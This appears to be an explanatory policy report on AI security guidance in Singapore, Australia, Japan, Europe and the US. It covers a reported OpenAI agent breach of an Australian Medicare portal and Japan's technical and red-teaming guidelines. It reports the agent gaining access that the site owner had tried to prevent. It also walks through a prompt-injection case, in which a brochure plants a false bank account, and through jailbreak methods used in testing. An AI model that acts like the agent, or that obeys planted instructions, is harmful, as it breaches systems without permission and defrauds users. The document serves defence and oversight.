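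Her colleague Tan Kiat How told parliament the next day that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents and that the government is reviewing how to strengthen them, according to The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. Teo wanted to limit what agents can access as well as instruct them on what to do, with stronger safeguards where the potential harm is greater or harder to repair. This approach would suit the Medicare case better than most of the written guidance does.

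Teo also explained why Singapore doesn't require AI developers to give the government access to their models. She said that access alone doesn't give a complete picture of the risks, and that a "rigid requirement" might lead companies to limit their cooperation. Singapore prefers to ask for access where it is useful and to draw on other sources, such as foreign AI safety institutes.

This is a reasonable argument for a small country, because a company that dislikes the terms can offer its newest models elsewhere first. But a company has the least reason to cooperate when it has something embarrassing to reveal. The argument also applies much less to notification, because a company can tell an agency by email that an agent has broken into its website, whereas testing a model in advance is expensive, requires skilled staff and may expose trade secrets.

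One member, Alex Yam, asked whether AI developers must promptly notify the authorities of cyber incidents. The Straits Times' *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S’pore government agencies* reports that the ministers pointed to existing channels, including CSA's emergency response team and GovTech's programme for reporting vulnerabilities. Teo said the government was considering whether it needed further reporting arrangements, so Singapore has not ruled out a duty to notify.

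Tan cited an existing rule that organisations must report leaks of personal data affecting 500 or more people. This would cover a recent case he mentioned, in which an employee's bad prompt to an AI tool exposed the email addresses of more than 95,000 customers of the food company Bee Cheng Hiang. The rule would not cover a breach like the one in Australia, where the agent apparently took no personal data.

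Tan also told organisations not to wait for others to inform them of attacks. Criminals can download open-weight models, which anyone can run and modify, and won't report their own attacks. He is right that a reporting duty on AI companies can't replace good defences, but it could still help with accidents at companies willing to obey the law.

### The case for a duty to notify

News of the breach took about 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI apparently didn't notice the breach for the first 54 days, and then took another 29 to tell Services Australia. The news took nine more days to get from Services Australia to the Prime Minister's office.

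The best argument for a duty is that for 29 days, OpenAI knew of a weakness in a government website that the website's owner didn't know about, and a criminal could have found the same weakness. According to HeadTopics, Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that AI has cut the time between the detection and exploitation of a vulnerability from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Even if ten hours is far too low for an obscure statistics portal, a month is a long time to leave the owner uninformed.

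OpenAI's later notice to New South Wales suggests that companies can report within 48 hours. A 48-hour deadline, counted from discovery, would have brought the report in the Medicare case forward by about 27 days. According to Computertrends, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Their support is some evidence that mandatory reporting would be manageable, although it would be easier for them than for a small company with no security team.

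A badly designed reporting duty could discourage companies from looking for incidents, because they might expect a fine for whatever they find. OpenAI found this incident because it went back through billions of old runs after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The Australian government appears to have considered this problem, since it is expected to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. Requiring companies to monitor their agents would also help, because it could shorten the time before discovery, which was 54 days in this case. A reporting deadline counted from discovery wouldn't affect that delay.

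Legislators would also have to decide which incidents companies must report. Agents visit huge numbers of websites, and websites routinely refuse requests. If companies had to report every refusal, agencies could easily miss a serious incident among all the reports. A threshold based on personal data, like Singapore's, would be too narrow. It might be better to require a report whenever an agent gets access that the system's owner had tried to prevent, whatever data it finds.

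Australia has not yet created a reporting duty for AI companies. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for the rapid review covered reporting thresholds, AI companies' duty to notify and whether existing offences are adequate. The resulting recommendation is to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it sets no rule or start date. Some news outlets were therefore premature in saying that the new measures already oblige companies to report.

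The government's stated plans go further than the recommendation. Albanese said that national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would require companies to report incidents properly, and he announced a new regulator that can impose significant penalties. The government expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Officials are also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system.

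It is uncertain whether OpenAI broke any existing law. HeadTopics says the agent did not, but it also reports that police never opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Arab48, citing the Associated Press, described the legal position as unclear, which seems the safer reading.

A duty to notify also requires someone to receive the notice. OpenAI sent its report to an address that Services Australia had set up for such reports, but the report took nine days to reach the officials who coordinate the national response. The government could give AI companies a single contact point that staff monitor around the clock, and require whoever receives a report of an intrusion to pass it on before they finish checking it.

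## Japan's 2026 guidelines on technical measures for AI security

The technical guidelines that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) issued on 27 March 2026 are narrower in scope than the guidance from Singapore and Australia. They mainly cover systems built on large language models and leave out agents such as the one that got into the Medicare portal. Within that scope, they are more detailed than CSA's Companion Guide. An 18-page annex to the 23-page main text explains where in a system each measure belongs and includes sample wording for a chatbot's instructions.

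### The AI Guidelines for Business

The technical guidelines add detail to part of a broader document, the AI Guidelines for Business, which MIC publishes with the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The two ministries first issued it in April 2024, merging three earlier sets of guidelines. Its main part covers the aims of AI governance ("why") and the principles to follow ("what"), and an annex covers the methods ("how").

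Security is one of the principles, so it applies to every business that develops, provides or uses AI. According to MIC, the annex already outlines some methods for achieving security. The technical guidelines add specific techniques for language models.

The current edition, MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), came out four days after the technical guidelines and isn't legally binding. The ministries advise businesses to match their precautions to the likelihood and severity of harm, because too many precautions can cancel out the benefits of using AI. For security, this would mean giving stronger protection to a chatbot that handles medical records than to one that suggests lunch menus.

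MIC and METI divide businesses into three roles:

- An *AI developer* builds and trains models, and may keep improving them through further training after release.
- An *AI provider* puts an AI system into a product or service and offers it to others.
- An *AI business user* uses that product or service in its work, in the way the provider intended.

A company can have several roles, and a role can belong to a single department. For example, if a hospital's IT department builds a chatbot on a rented model, it is the provider and the wards that use the chatbot are business users. If the IT department also fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on the hospital's own documents, it takes on some of a developer's work. The guidelines are not intended for people who use AI outside business or for companies that only supply data.

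MIC wrote the technical guidelines for developers and providers only. They contain no measures for a hospital that subscribes to a finished chatbot, whereas CSA wrote mainly for that kind of reader. The hospital could still ask its supplier about the measures for providers. MIC took its definitions of the roles from version 1.1 of the AI Guidelines for Business, so readers may want to check them against version 1.2.

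### How MIC wrote the technical guidelines

Two government plans of June 2025 called for AI security guidelines, and one gave MIC until the end of March 2026. MIC set up an AI Security Subcommittee under its Cyber Security Task Force, chaired by Waseda University professor Tatsuya Mori. It asked the subcommittee to consider how developers and providers could implement technical measures, and how to promote those measures. The subcommittee first met on 18 September 2025 and reported in December.

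MIC published drafts of the main text and annex on 26 December and accepted comments until 29 January 2026. It received 52 submissions, 14 from companies and associations and 38 from individuals, and finished four days before its deadline. The tight schedule may partly explain why the final text differs so little from the draft.

### Systems and threats

MIC excludes agents because, in its view, the technology is developing too fast to settle yet which threats and defences are specific to them. In the comments that MIC published with its replies, Cisco objected that the exclusion contradicts MIC's own introduction, which names agents as a source of new threats. MIC's diagram of a typical system includes an *orchestrator*, the software that passes information between the language model, the document store and any outside systems. Cisco argued that the same diagram would describe an agent if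 the orchestrator fed results from outside systems back to the model in a loop.

In reply to a similar comment from Fujitsu, MIC explained that an orchestrator follows a plan fixed in advance, while an agent acts autonomously to reach a goal. However, a provider can turn one into the other with a fairly small software change. CSA published advice on agents less than three months later, with the option of revising it. MIC also promises to supplement its guidelines as needed, so its reason for waiting is not very convincing. Some of the measures, such as limited permissions, would also protect an agent, so a provider whose chatbot gradually gains tools should keep them and add CSA's taint tracing.

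MIC concentrates on prompt injection and denial of service because an attacker can carry out both just by entering prompts. It deals more briefly with data poisoning, tampered models and model extraction, which require either preparation or persistent access to the model. These priorities are sensible for most chatbot providers, but MIC tells readers to consider an attack's possible impact as well as its ease. That impact depends on what the system is for.

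The guidelines' main list of threats omits inference attacks on language models. The consultancy PwC asked MIC to add them, since the annex already describes them for image recognition. MIC declined because the main threats to the two kinds of model may differ. But the annex also cites reports that attackers can transfer these techniques to models that process both images and text, so providers with sensitive training data should still consider them.

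The annex covers image recognition because many language models now accept pictures. For evasion attacks, it recommends adversarial training, which means adding manipulated images to the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly. Another defence is to make a copy of each image with fewer colours, which can remove an attacker's tiny alterations. If the model classifies the original as a speed limit sign and the copy as a "no vehicles" sign, someone may have altered the original. MIC warns that defences for image recognisers may not work for language models that accept images.

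### Measures for developers

MIC's main measures, by threat and role, are as follows. It does not claim that the list is complete.

| Threat | Developers | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Train the model to refuse harmful requests and rank instructions | Strengthen the system prompt, check prompts and answers, limit permissions |
| Indirect prompt injection | Same training | Same measures, plus checks on external data |
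| Denial of service | Same training | Strengthen the system prompt, check prompts, limit their length and frequency |
| Data poisoning | Same training, and check the training data | Check answers and any data used for fine-tuning |
| Tampered model | None listed | Check that the model is trustworthy |
| Model extraction | None listed | Withhold word probabilities and limit requests |

Developers can use two methods to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example prompts paired with suitable answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Both methods make refusals more likely but don't guarantee them, so an unusual prompt may still get a harmful answer.

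The same methods can teach a model to rank instructions. For example, it might learn to put the system prompt above anything a user types or a web page contains. If the system prompt forbids discussing salaries and a user asks for the pay scale, the model should refuse. According to MIC, a lower-ranked instruction does not apply when it conflicts with a higher one. This suggests a gap, because an attacker's instruction may not conflict with any higher-ranked instruction. If the system prompt doesn't mention telephone numbers, a hidden instruction to add a false one to the answer could get through.

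MIC recommends testing models with a tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) and a dataset from the National Institute of Informatics (NII). NII also runs Ailbreak, an online game in which players attack language models. Of the roughly 58,000 attempts collected through the game, 8,911 (about 15%) succeeded. The rate for a real chatbot could be quite different, but an attacker who can keep trying may need to succeed only once.

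### Measures for providers

Providers have more options because they control the software around the model. They can add *guardrails*, separate programs that check text entering or leaving the model and can block it.

The *system prompt* is the easiest place to start. MIC suggests using it to set out the chatbot's role and rules, forbidden kinds of request, and what to do when a user tries to change the rules. One sample prompt instructs the model to treat users' input as data rather than commands. The model may still follow a cleverly worded command, so providers should assume that an attacker could obtain the system prompt. MIC advises them to keep passwords and access keys out of it and preferably store them in a key management system, separate from the program.

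*Checks on text* can use a blocklist or a second language model. A blocklist might reject any prompt that contains "drop table", a command that deletes part of a database. It is fast, but it misses attacks that are not on the list. A second model can detect a request to delete customer records even if it is worded differently, but it makes mistakes and slows the system down. MIC recommends combining the two. Providers can apply the same checks to answers, for instance to block any that contain a home address.

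*Separating external data* helps the model distinguish a user's question from the documents it reads. The system puts labels around each, and the system prompt says that documents are only for reference. The provider can also attach a trust level, such as high for a government announcement and low for an anonymous forum post. If the developer trained the model to rank instructions using a particular format, MIC suggests using that format. This all depends on the model following the labels.

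*Permissions* still apply after an injection succeeds, as they do for agents. In MIC's example, a user asks a chatbot to delete every file on a computer, and the model writes the command. The orchestrator can carry it out only if it has administrator rights. Similarly, an orchestrator with read-only access to a database can't change the records, although it might still reveal them.

Fujitsu thought MIC should use a less risky example, because designers should avoid systems that handle such commands directly. MIC replied that providers can be expected to build systems in which a model writes commands. Both may be right, but when providers have a choice, a narrower tool is safer, as it is for agents.

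Defending against denial of service requires limits on use. A limit on prompt length stops an attacker from submitting very long texts for summary, while a rate limit restricts how often requests can arrive. MIC's overview doesn't list checks on answers as a defence against this attack, but the annex recommends limiting the length of answers. Providers should adopt this limit too, since a short prompt can produce a very long answer. MIC's sample system prompt forbids endless tasks to prevent repeated tool calls, but a maximum number of calls enforced by the orchestrator would be more reliable.

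Providers can defend against model extraction by no longer returning the probability of each word. Some services return these probabilities because customers use them to look for signs that the model has invented something. If customers need them, the provider can round them or add small random changes instead. An attacker can still train a substitute on the words alone, so these measures make copying harder and probably slower but don't prevent it.

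MIC says less about poisoned data and tampered models. It advises checking where data came from and how others have processed it, reading what the model's developer discloses, and perhaps testing the model with the tools mentioned above. A backdoor could remain undetected after all these checks. ASD's supply-chain paper would help providers that download models, because it covers safe file formats and MIC gives no comparable advice on them.

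### An indirect prompt injection, layer by layer

MIC's guidelines include two worked cases: a public chatbot that fetches information from the internet and an internal one that answers from company documents. The internal chatbot case shows how the defences combine against an indirect prompt injection.

Suppose a manufacturer runs such a chatbot for its staff. A fraudster sends the purchasing department a brochure that appears to come from a regular supplier. It contains an instruction, in tiny type, for any AI that reads it to give a new bank account for paying the supplier's invoices. An employee adds the brochure to the document store, and a month later a colleague in accounts asks the chatbot where to send a payment to the supplier.

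1. **Access to the store.** MIC advises providers to restrict who can add documents and to check the store for malicious data, for example when it changes. The fraudster has no access, but the employee does and adds the brochure in good faith. A check at this point could catch the instruction before anyone asks a question.
2. **Access to documents.** Each document can have a tag showing which departments and ranks may see it. If only purchasing could retrieve the brochure, the colleague would be safe. But accounts has good reasons to read suppliers' documents, so the tag probably allows it.
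3. **The question.** A guardrail checks the colleague's prompt and finds nothing wrong with it. MIC lists this check as a defence against indirect injection, which makes sense in its own scenario, where the attacker also types the prompt. It does nothing when the person asking is innocent.
4. **The retrieved text.** A second check examines the brochure before the model reads it. A blocklist may miss the instruction, because a sentence about a bank account contains no suspicious command. A guardrail model has a better chance, since a brochure has no reason to give orders to an AI.
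5. **The labels.** The system marks the brochure as external data. If it gives everything in the company's own store a high trust level, the label will be misleading. The trust level should depend on who wrote the document, not where the company keeps it.
6. **The model.** The system prompt tells the model to ignore instructions in documents, and the developer has trained it to put the system prompt first. The model will probably obey, but neither measure guarantees it.
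7. **The answer.** Another guardrail looks for passwords and personal data. The false account number looks like a normal answer to the question, so it passes unless the provider has added a rule to compare account numbers with the supplier register.
8. **The orchestrator's permissions.** The chatbot can only read documents, so it can't make the payment. The colleague can, and may believe the answer.

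The manufacturer's last defence is a rule that staff must phone a supplier before using new bank details. MIC accepts that its measures can't remove the threat and expects organisations to reduce it by using several together. This works best when the measures fail for different reasons. The guardrail model and the main model both process the same brochure, so wording that causes one to fail might also cause the other to fail. Permissions avoid this problem, but here they only limit the damage.

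If the fraudster wanted to steal information instead, the permissions would help more, because the chatbot could only retrieve documents that the employee asking was allowed to see. The instruction might still cause the employee's browser to send those documents to an outside server. MIC suggests asking the user to approve such connections, which it considers effective to some extent.

### The Japan Association of New Economy's comments

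The Japan Association of New Economy is a business group whose representative director, Hiroshi Mikitani, founded the internet company Rakuten. It summarised its views in English in *Submission of Comments on the MIC's Draft "Guidelines on Technical Measures for Ensuring AI Security"* (2026). Its full submission, in Japanese, makes nine comments, three of which Rakuten also sent to MIC in almost the same words.

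| What the association wanted | MIC's reply |
|---|---|
| Regular updates, and early advice on agents and image generators | It will follow developments and respond as necessary |
| Clearer reasons for concentrating on prompt injection and denial of service | Attackers need only prompts, and the impact is also large |
| The same term for tampered models as Japan AISI uses | The two terms describe different attacks |
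| A statement that checking training data is indispensable | The need depends on the system's purpose |
| Guardrails that companies can adjust to their work | It will consider this in future policy |
| Advice on balancing logs with employees' privacy | A footnote already says that storage and access vary by system |
| Guidance on how strictly to separate confidential data | The answer depends on the system's purpose and conditions |
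| Separate treatment of attacks on AI and attacks that use AI | The guidelines address threats to the security of AI |

MIC changed nothing in response to these comments. Its position on training data was reasonable for providers that rent a model without fine-tuning it, because they have no training data to check. But MIC says in the final text only that checking "may be important" in some cases, which is weak advice for companies that do train models. The association's example was a language model that helps to run a mobile phone network. MIC could have firmly recommended the check for developers and for providers that fine-tune.

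MIC should also have given a fuller answer to the comment on confidential data. The association described an advertising agency that holds several clients' secrets and wants to know whether tags are enough to keep them apart or whether it needs physically separate storage. The annex offers tags and separate areas within one database. One mistaken tag could show a client's plans to a team working for its rival. MIC is right that the choice depends on the system, but it could have explained this trade-off without setting a rule for everyone.

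The association was concerned about guardrails because, in a trial it reported, a harassment detector flagged legitimate conversations about a company's own content. A filter that interprets metaphors literally could cause the same problem for an advertising agency. The annex warns that guardrail models make mistakes, but it doesn't explain how to measure false alarms or decide how many are acceptable. If a filter blocks too much ordinary work, employees may turn to a chatbot that the company doesn't control.

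### Other comments and changes to the text

Sixteen comments from individuals, many of them apparently artists, concerned data poisoning. Some illustrators add faint noise to their pictures with tools such as Glaze and Nightshade, so that AI models can't easily learn from them. The commenters feared that MIC's definition would class this self-defence as an attack. MIC told most of them that the guidelines describe attacks in general and don't decide whether a particular act is one.

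The noise can spoil a developer's training whatever the artist intended. One commenter proposed that developers obtain data from its owners under contract, with an assurance that nobody has altered it. This would address the artists' complaint and much of the security risk, but it would probably be expensive for a large dataset. MIC didn't add the proposal and referred to its existing footnote on checking training data.

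Toshiba asked about the legal effect of the guidelines. Japanese law protects a trade secret only if its owner has managed it as a secret. The main text suggests that data in a system with MIC's measures would meet this requirement even if it leaked. MIC replied more cautiously that the measures aren't compulsory for meeting the requirement and are only one factor in deciding whether a company has met it. The final text doesn't include this explanation, so a company that reads it alone could overestimate its protection.

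Most of the changes MIC made to the main text of its draft were footnotes. MIC added that configuration mistakes can also create threats, that attackers can poison the documents used for retrieval, and that red teaming helps check whether defences work. It also gave examples of what makes an attack more likely, such as outside connections and the kinds of people who use the system.

The draft said that a system "should not disclose" some stored data and system prompts. An individual commenter feared that AI companies would cite this to refuse requests from copyright owners who suspected that a system contained their work. In response, MIC changed "disclose" to "output", which makes it clearer that the sentence concerns a chatbot's answers.

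MIC made more practical improvements to the annex. The draft listed environment variables (settings that a program reads from the computer it runs on) before key management systems as places to store passwords and access keys. After PwC pointed out that other programs on the computer may be able to read those settings, MIC reversed the order and warned that an attacker who breaks into the AI system could steal the keys. It also added OWASP to the annex's list of sources of information on new threats.

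MIC received two opposing comments on asking users to approve a system's actions. A Japanese association of consumer advisers wanted more confirmation messages, especially before a system sends information outside. An individual warned that people who see too many messages stop reading them carefully. In its final wording, MIC recommends considering how much an action could affect the user when deciding whether to ask for approval. This is a sensible compromise, though providers will have to decide themselves which actions are serious enough to require approval.

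## Japan's guide to red teaming AI systems

A provider that has installed MIC's guardrails, labels and permissions still needs to test whether they stop attacks. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) is the government's guidance on this testing. It divides the work into fifteen steps, from the first proposal to the follow-up after repairs.

Japan AISI published the first version of the guide on 25 September 2024. For version 1.10, dated 31 March 2025, it did its own red teaming of a retrieval system, then added an annex with a worked example and samples of the documents a red team writes. Version 1.10 was still the latest on Japan AISI's page for the guide in August 2026.

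Like MIC's technical guidelines, the guide is for developers and providers of systems built on large language models. It covers AI safety as a whole, so a red team has to consider harmful output, misinformation, fairness, unintended uses, privacy and robustness as well as security. For example, the team might test whether a chatbot insults customers and whether a stranger can make it reveal customers' records.

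### The fifteen steps

The *attack planner* designs and carries out the attacks, and must be independent of the *system manager*, who runs the AI system and will have to fix it. *AI system experts* include data scientists and people who know the field in which the system is used, such as pharmacists for a medical chatbot. The planner and the experts form the red team. Executives approve the exercise, and the departments for risk, IT and information security help where necessary.

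| Step | Who does most of the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide to test | System manager or security department, then executives | Approved proposal and a red team |
| 2. Find money and people | System manager | Budget, staff and any outside contract |
| 3. Plan | Red team | Plan with scope and schedule |
| 4. Prepare the environment | Red team and system manager | Accounts, access rights and notices to people affected |
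| 5. Agree on escalation | Red team and system manager | Rules for stopping the test and reporting emergencies |
| 6. Write risk scenarios | Everyone, led by the attack planner | Rated list of what could go wrong |
| 7. Write attack scenarios | Attack planner | Plans for causing those harms |
| 8. Attack | Attack planner | Procedures and results |
| 9. Keep records | Red team | Logs and screenshots |
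| 10. Clean up | Red team, IT and security staff | Temporary accounts closed, defences restored |
| 11. Analyse | Attack planner | Confirmed weaknesses and their preconditions |
| 12. Report the results | Attack planner | Report that the other participants check for errors |
| 13. Write the final report | System manager | Assessment of the effect on the business |
| 14. Plan improvements | System manager, then executives | Approved improvement plan |
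| 15. Follow up | System manager | Progress reports and, if necessary, another test |

An organisation without enough expertise can hire an outside attack planner. The planner may see confidential information, so Japan AISI recommends a contract that requires security measures, forbids subcontracting and allows audits. The sample final report that Japan AISI published with the guide has a four-month schedule. A small provider may not have the resources for that, but Japan AISI lets organisations adapt the steps.

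Having two reports separates the facts from the judgement of how much they matter. The second report is harder to keep impartial because it is written by the manager whose system failed the test, so executives would benefit from reading the planner's report too.

### What testers need

The attack planner starts by collecting diagrams of the system and its network, the system prompt, a list of existing defences, any limits on requests, and the results of earlier tests.

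In a *black-box* test, the planner, like most outside attackers, knows nothing about how the system works inside. In a *white-box* test, the planner knows the design and can, for example, tailor an attack to the system prompt. A *gray-box* test falls between the two. A company that rents a model can usually test the model itself only as a black box, because the supplier keeps its parameters and training data private. But the company can give the planner full details of its own software. In a short test, this is probably better than making the planner guess, since a real attacker may have months to work out the same details.

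The team also has to choose where to test. Attacks on the live system give the most realistic results, but they can slow it down for customers. If the system learns from its users' conversations, the attacks can also leave bad data in it. A staging environment, which is a close copy used for testing, avoids these problems, but the results may differ from those on the live system.

A supplier's terms can restrict the test further. If the licence limits the number of queries, Japan AISI tells teams to avoid denial-of-service attacks. A provider that rents its model may therefore be unable to test its protection against these attacks, which are one of the two threats that MIC considers most important.

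Red teaming can also set off many security alerts, so Japan AISI suggests asking staff to suppress some of them. But the planner's report should state whether the operators noticed the successful attacks, which is hard to judge if their alerts were off. It would make sense to leave the alerts on for at least part of the test.

### A retrieval chatbot, from risk to finding

The annex, the *Detailed Explanation Document*, uses the example of an internal chatbot that answers employees' questions from company documents. The assets to protect are the company's know-how and personal information.

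The organisation first decides how much each aspect of safety matters for the system. In the example, the required level is high for harmful output, misinformation and security, and medium for privacy. Medium seems low for a system that holds personal information.

The participants then describe what could go wrong, and rate the impact of each risk and the feasibility of the attack:

| Risk | Impact | Feasibility | Test it? |
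|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious prompt extracts confidential information or causes other improper behaviour | High | High | Yes |
| Someone adds false data to the document store | High | Medium | Yes |
| A denial-of-service attack stops the system or runs up its costs | High | Medium to high | Yes |
| A manipulated input produces a harmful answer | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| The chatbot shows users documents that they may not open | High | Low | No |
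| An administrator uploads a restricted document by mistake | High | High | Yes |
| Garbled input makes the answers unreliable | Medium | Medium | Yes |

Japan AISI appears to have set aside the risk involving document permissions because the system it tested didn't manage access rights. Other companies should check their own systems before doing the same. If a chatbot searches restricted files, as in Wong's example of the intern, this risk may be the most important one to test.

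The annex also suggests combining the ratings by giving each a score from one to three and adding the scores. A leak of confidential information that only an expert could cause then gets four points, the same as a minor fault that anyone could cause. Few companies would consider these equally serious. Japan AISI allows organisations to use their own method, and a company with valuable secrets should probably give more weight to impact.

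For each risk it chooses, the attack planner writes one or more attack scenarios, which set out where the attack would enter and how it could get past the defences. Suppose the risk is that the chatbot reveals an employee's personal details to someone else. The main guide divides this into three checks:

1. **Before the model:** does the database contain more confidential information about employees than the chatbot needs?
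2. **In the model:** if an attacker pretends to be an employee, will the model reveal that employee's information?
3. **After the model:** does the information get past the filter on answers and reach the attacker?

The division shows which defence failed. If the model outputs a home address but the filter blocks it, the company has a weakness to fix but hasn't yet had a leak. The first check doesn't require an attack, since someone can look in the database.

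The attack has three stages. The planner first uses an automated tool to send the model many known attack prompts, to learn which kinds of attack work on it. Examples include prompts that ask the model to play a role and prompts that disguise a forbidden word in code. These tools sometimes count a failed attack as a success, so a person has to check the results.

Next, the planner chooses a harmful answer to aim for and works backwards to a prompt that might produce it, adapting the methods that worked in the first stage. Finally, the planner tries the prepared attacks on the whole system and adjusts them after each answer. An AI agent can help write new attacks and may find some that an expert would miss, but it needs careful instructions.

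Suppose the chatbot reveals a colleague's home address in three of twenty attempts. The planner's report would include the prompts and answers, the conditions for the attack, the reason for counting it as a success, and possible remedies. The system manager would then write a second report on how the leak could harm the company. If the weakness is urgent, the planner should tell the people responsible immediately, without waiting for either report.

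### From findings to repairs

Japan AISI advises managers to divide repairs into emergency, provisional and fundamental measures. In this example, the company could disconnect the personnel files the same day, add a filter for addresses the following week, and later rebuild the search so that it shows each employee only what they have permission to see. It might also change its procedures, such as who approves new documents.

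Another tester can use the records from step 9 to repeat the attack after the repair. However, Japan AISI has the organisation dissolve the red team once executives approve the improvement plan, before the follow-up. It also treats a new test as one way to follow up, alongside checking the settings or reviewing documents. Those two checks can confirm that a filter is on, but not that it stops the attack. An organisation that hires an outside planner should therefore include a retest in the contract.

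### When to test

Japan AISI advises that the first full test cover the whole system and happen before release. It also advises the red team to analyse risks while the developers are still planning the system, because design changes take less work then. If the team points out at that stage that the chatbot doesn't need personnel records, the developers can leave them out instead of building a filter for them.

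After release, organisations should test periodically and when something important changes, such as the system prompt, the security measures, the model's parameters or the data the system receives. Japan AISI doesn't set an interval for the periodic tests. Organisations can test one part of the system at a time, as in a security audit, or concentrate on a particular threat.

### What a passed test establishes

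If every attack fails, the organisation knows that its system, as configured during the test, resisted those attacks. This is useful, especially if they included the common attacks that criminals are likely to try first. But Japan AISI warns that a red team has limited time and resources, so real attackers may succeed even if the red team didn't.

Language models can respond differently to the same prompt, so Japan AISI tells teams to decide in advance what counts as a success and how many times to try each attack. For example, if an attack works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, a team that tries it twenty times has about a 36% chance of never seeing it work. With sixty attempts, that chance falls to about 5%. Even then, the team has tested only one attack, and there are countless ways to word a prompt.

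Japan AISI says that red teaming is unlikely to detect poisoned training data unless the team already has some information about it, such as a known backdoor. If a company rents a model, a good result for that model doesn't cover the company's own software.

A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one, because it proves that a weakness exists. So a customer comparing two suppliers shouldn't automatically prefer the one whose red team found nothing. The other may have hired a better team and fixed the weaknesses it found.

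### Japan AISI's tools and trials

The guide lists eight testing tools from other organisations, including Microsoft's PyRIT, NVIDIA's Garak and Project Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. The Japan AI Safety Institute later released its own evaluation environment, in September 2025, because businesses had struggled to turn its guides into specific test questions and datasets, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The environment contains both and is free, with source code that companies can adapt to their own systems.

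About ten companies joined a task force on the tool the following month, and about 100 people attended its public meeting in February 2026. Improvements planned from April 2026 will be based on the companies' comments. These figures show some interest in the tool, but the status report gives no test scores that would show how many weaknesses the tool finds or how often it raises a false alarm.

In March 2025, Japan AISI published a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems, which planners can use when they write attack scenarios. One of its researchers worked on a preliminary study of automated red teaming from January to April 2025, according to a biography in Japan AISI's slides.

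Japan AISI also took part in international trials. In July 2025, it and its counterparts abroad released reports on two joint testing exercises, one of which dealt with evaluating models in different languages. This matters to Japanese providers because a model that refuses a harmful request in English may still answer it in Japanese. In January 2026, Japan AISI joined Singapore's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge and invited Japanese security companies to take part so they could learn from other countries' testers.

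Japan AISI does all this with about 30 staff, some of them part-time, compared with about 60 at its US counterpart and 200 at the UK's. In December 2025, the Japanese cabinet adopted a plan to roughly double Japan AISI's staff immediately. Recruitment may be difficult because AI specialists are scarce and Japan AISI has to work within the limits on civil servants' terms of employment.

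## Threats and controls compared with Europe and the United States

European and US bodies describe mostly the same attacks as Singapore, Australia and Japan. They differ more in the controls they recommend for each attack and in how firmly they recommend them. Even if a Japanese provider has tested its chatbot with Japan AISI's guide, customers in Europe or the United States will probably ask about other documents.

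### The European documents

The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. Its thirteen principles cover a system from design to the end of its life, and each contains numbered provisions. When the government consulted on the plan in 2024, 80% of respondents supported it.

The Code assigns provisions to roles. *Developers* create or adapt a model or system. *System operators* run it in their own organisation or install it for a client. *Data custodians* control who may use the data and keep it accurate. A bank that trains its own fraud detector has all three roles, while a shop that rents a chatbot is mainly a system operator.

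The UK government always intended the Code to become an international standard. ETSI (2025), a European body that sets standards for telecommunications and related technologies, turned it into a technical specification in April 2025. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, followed in December as a full European standard. Its provisions are almost word for word those of the Code. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

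Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of cybersecurity, accuracy and robustness. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or help to run critical infrastructure. The article lists attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. Providers need measures to prevent, detect and respond to these where appropriate, but the article doesn't specify the measures.

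Two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting a harmonised standard to add that detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. EN 304 223 is a different standard, though its subject is so similar that a provider could easily confuse the two. Its entry in the catalogue of EVS, the Estonian standards body, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation behind it.

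### The US documents

The 2025 edition of the attack catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues is still the latest final version. It classifies attacks by type of model, stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and it discusses defences. NIST released a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on agents and indexes them separately.

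NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of security outcomes for organisations, to AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and planned a fuller public draft for 2026. The Profile's three focus areas are securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. ASD covers these subjects in separate papers. Only securing AI systems is relevant here, and Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a power grid that uses AI to balance loads.

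NIST is also writing *control overlays* for AI. Its publication SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls for any computer system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a set of controls from a baseline like this, adapted to a particular use and with extra guidance. For example, the catalogue's access controls might become specific advice on who can change a fraud detector's training data. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses: language-model assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the development of AI systems.

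The overlays are behind schedule. NIST aimed to issue the first public draft early in the US fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive models, which was still the newest document on the project's page in October 2026.

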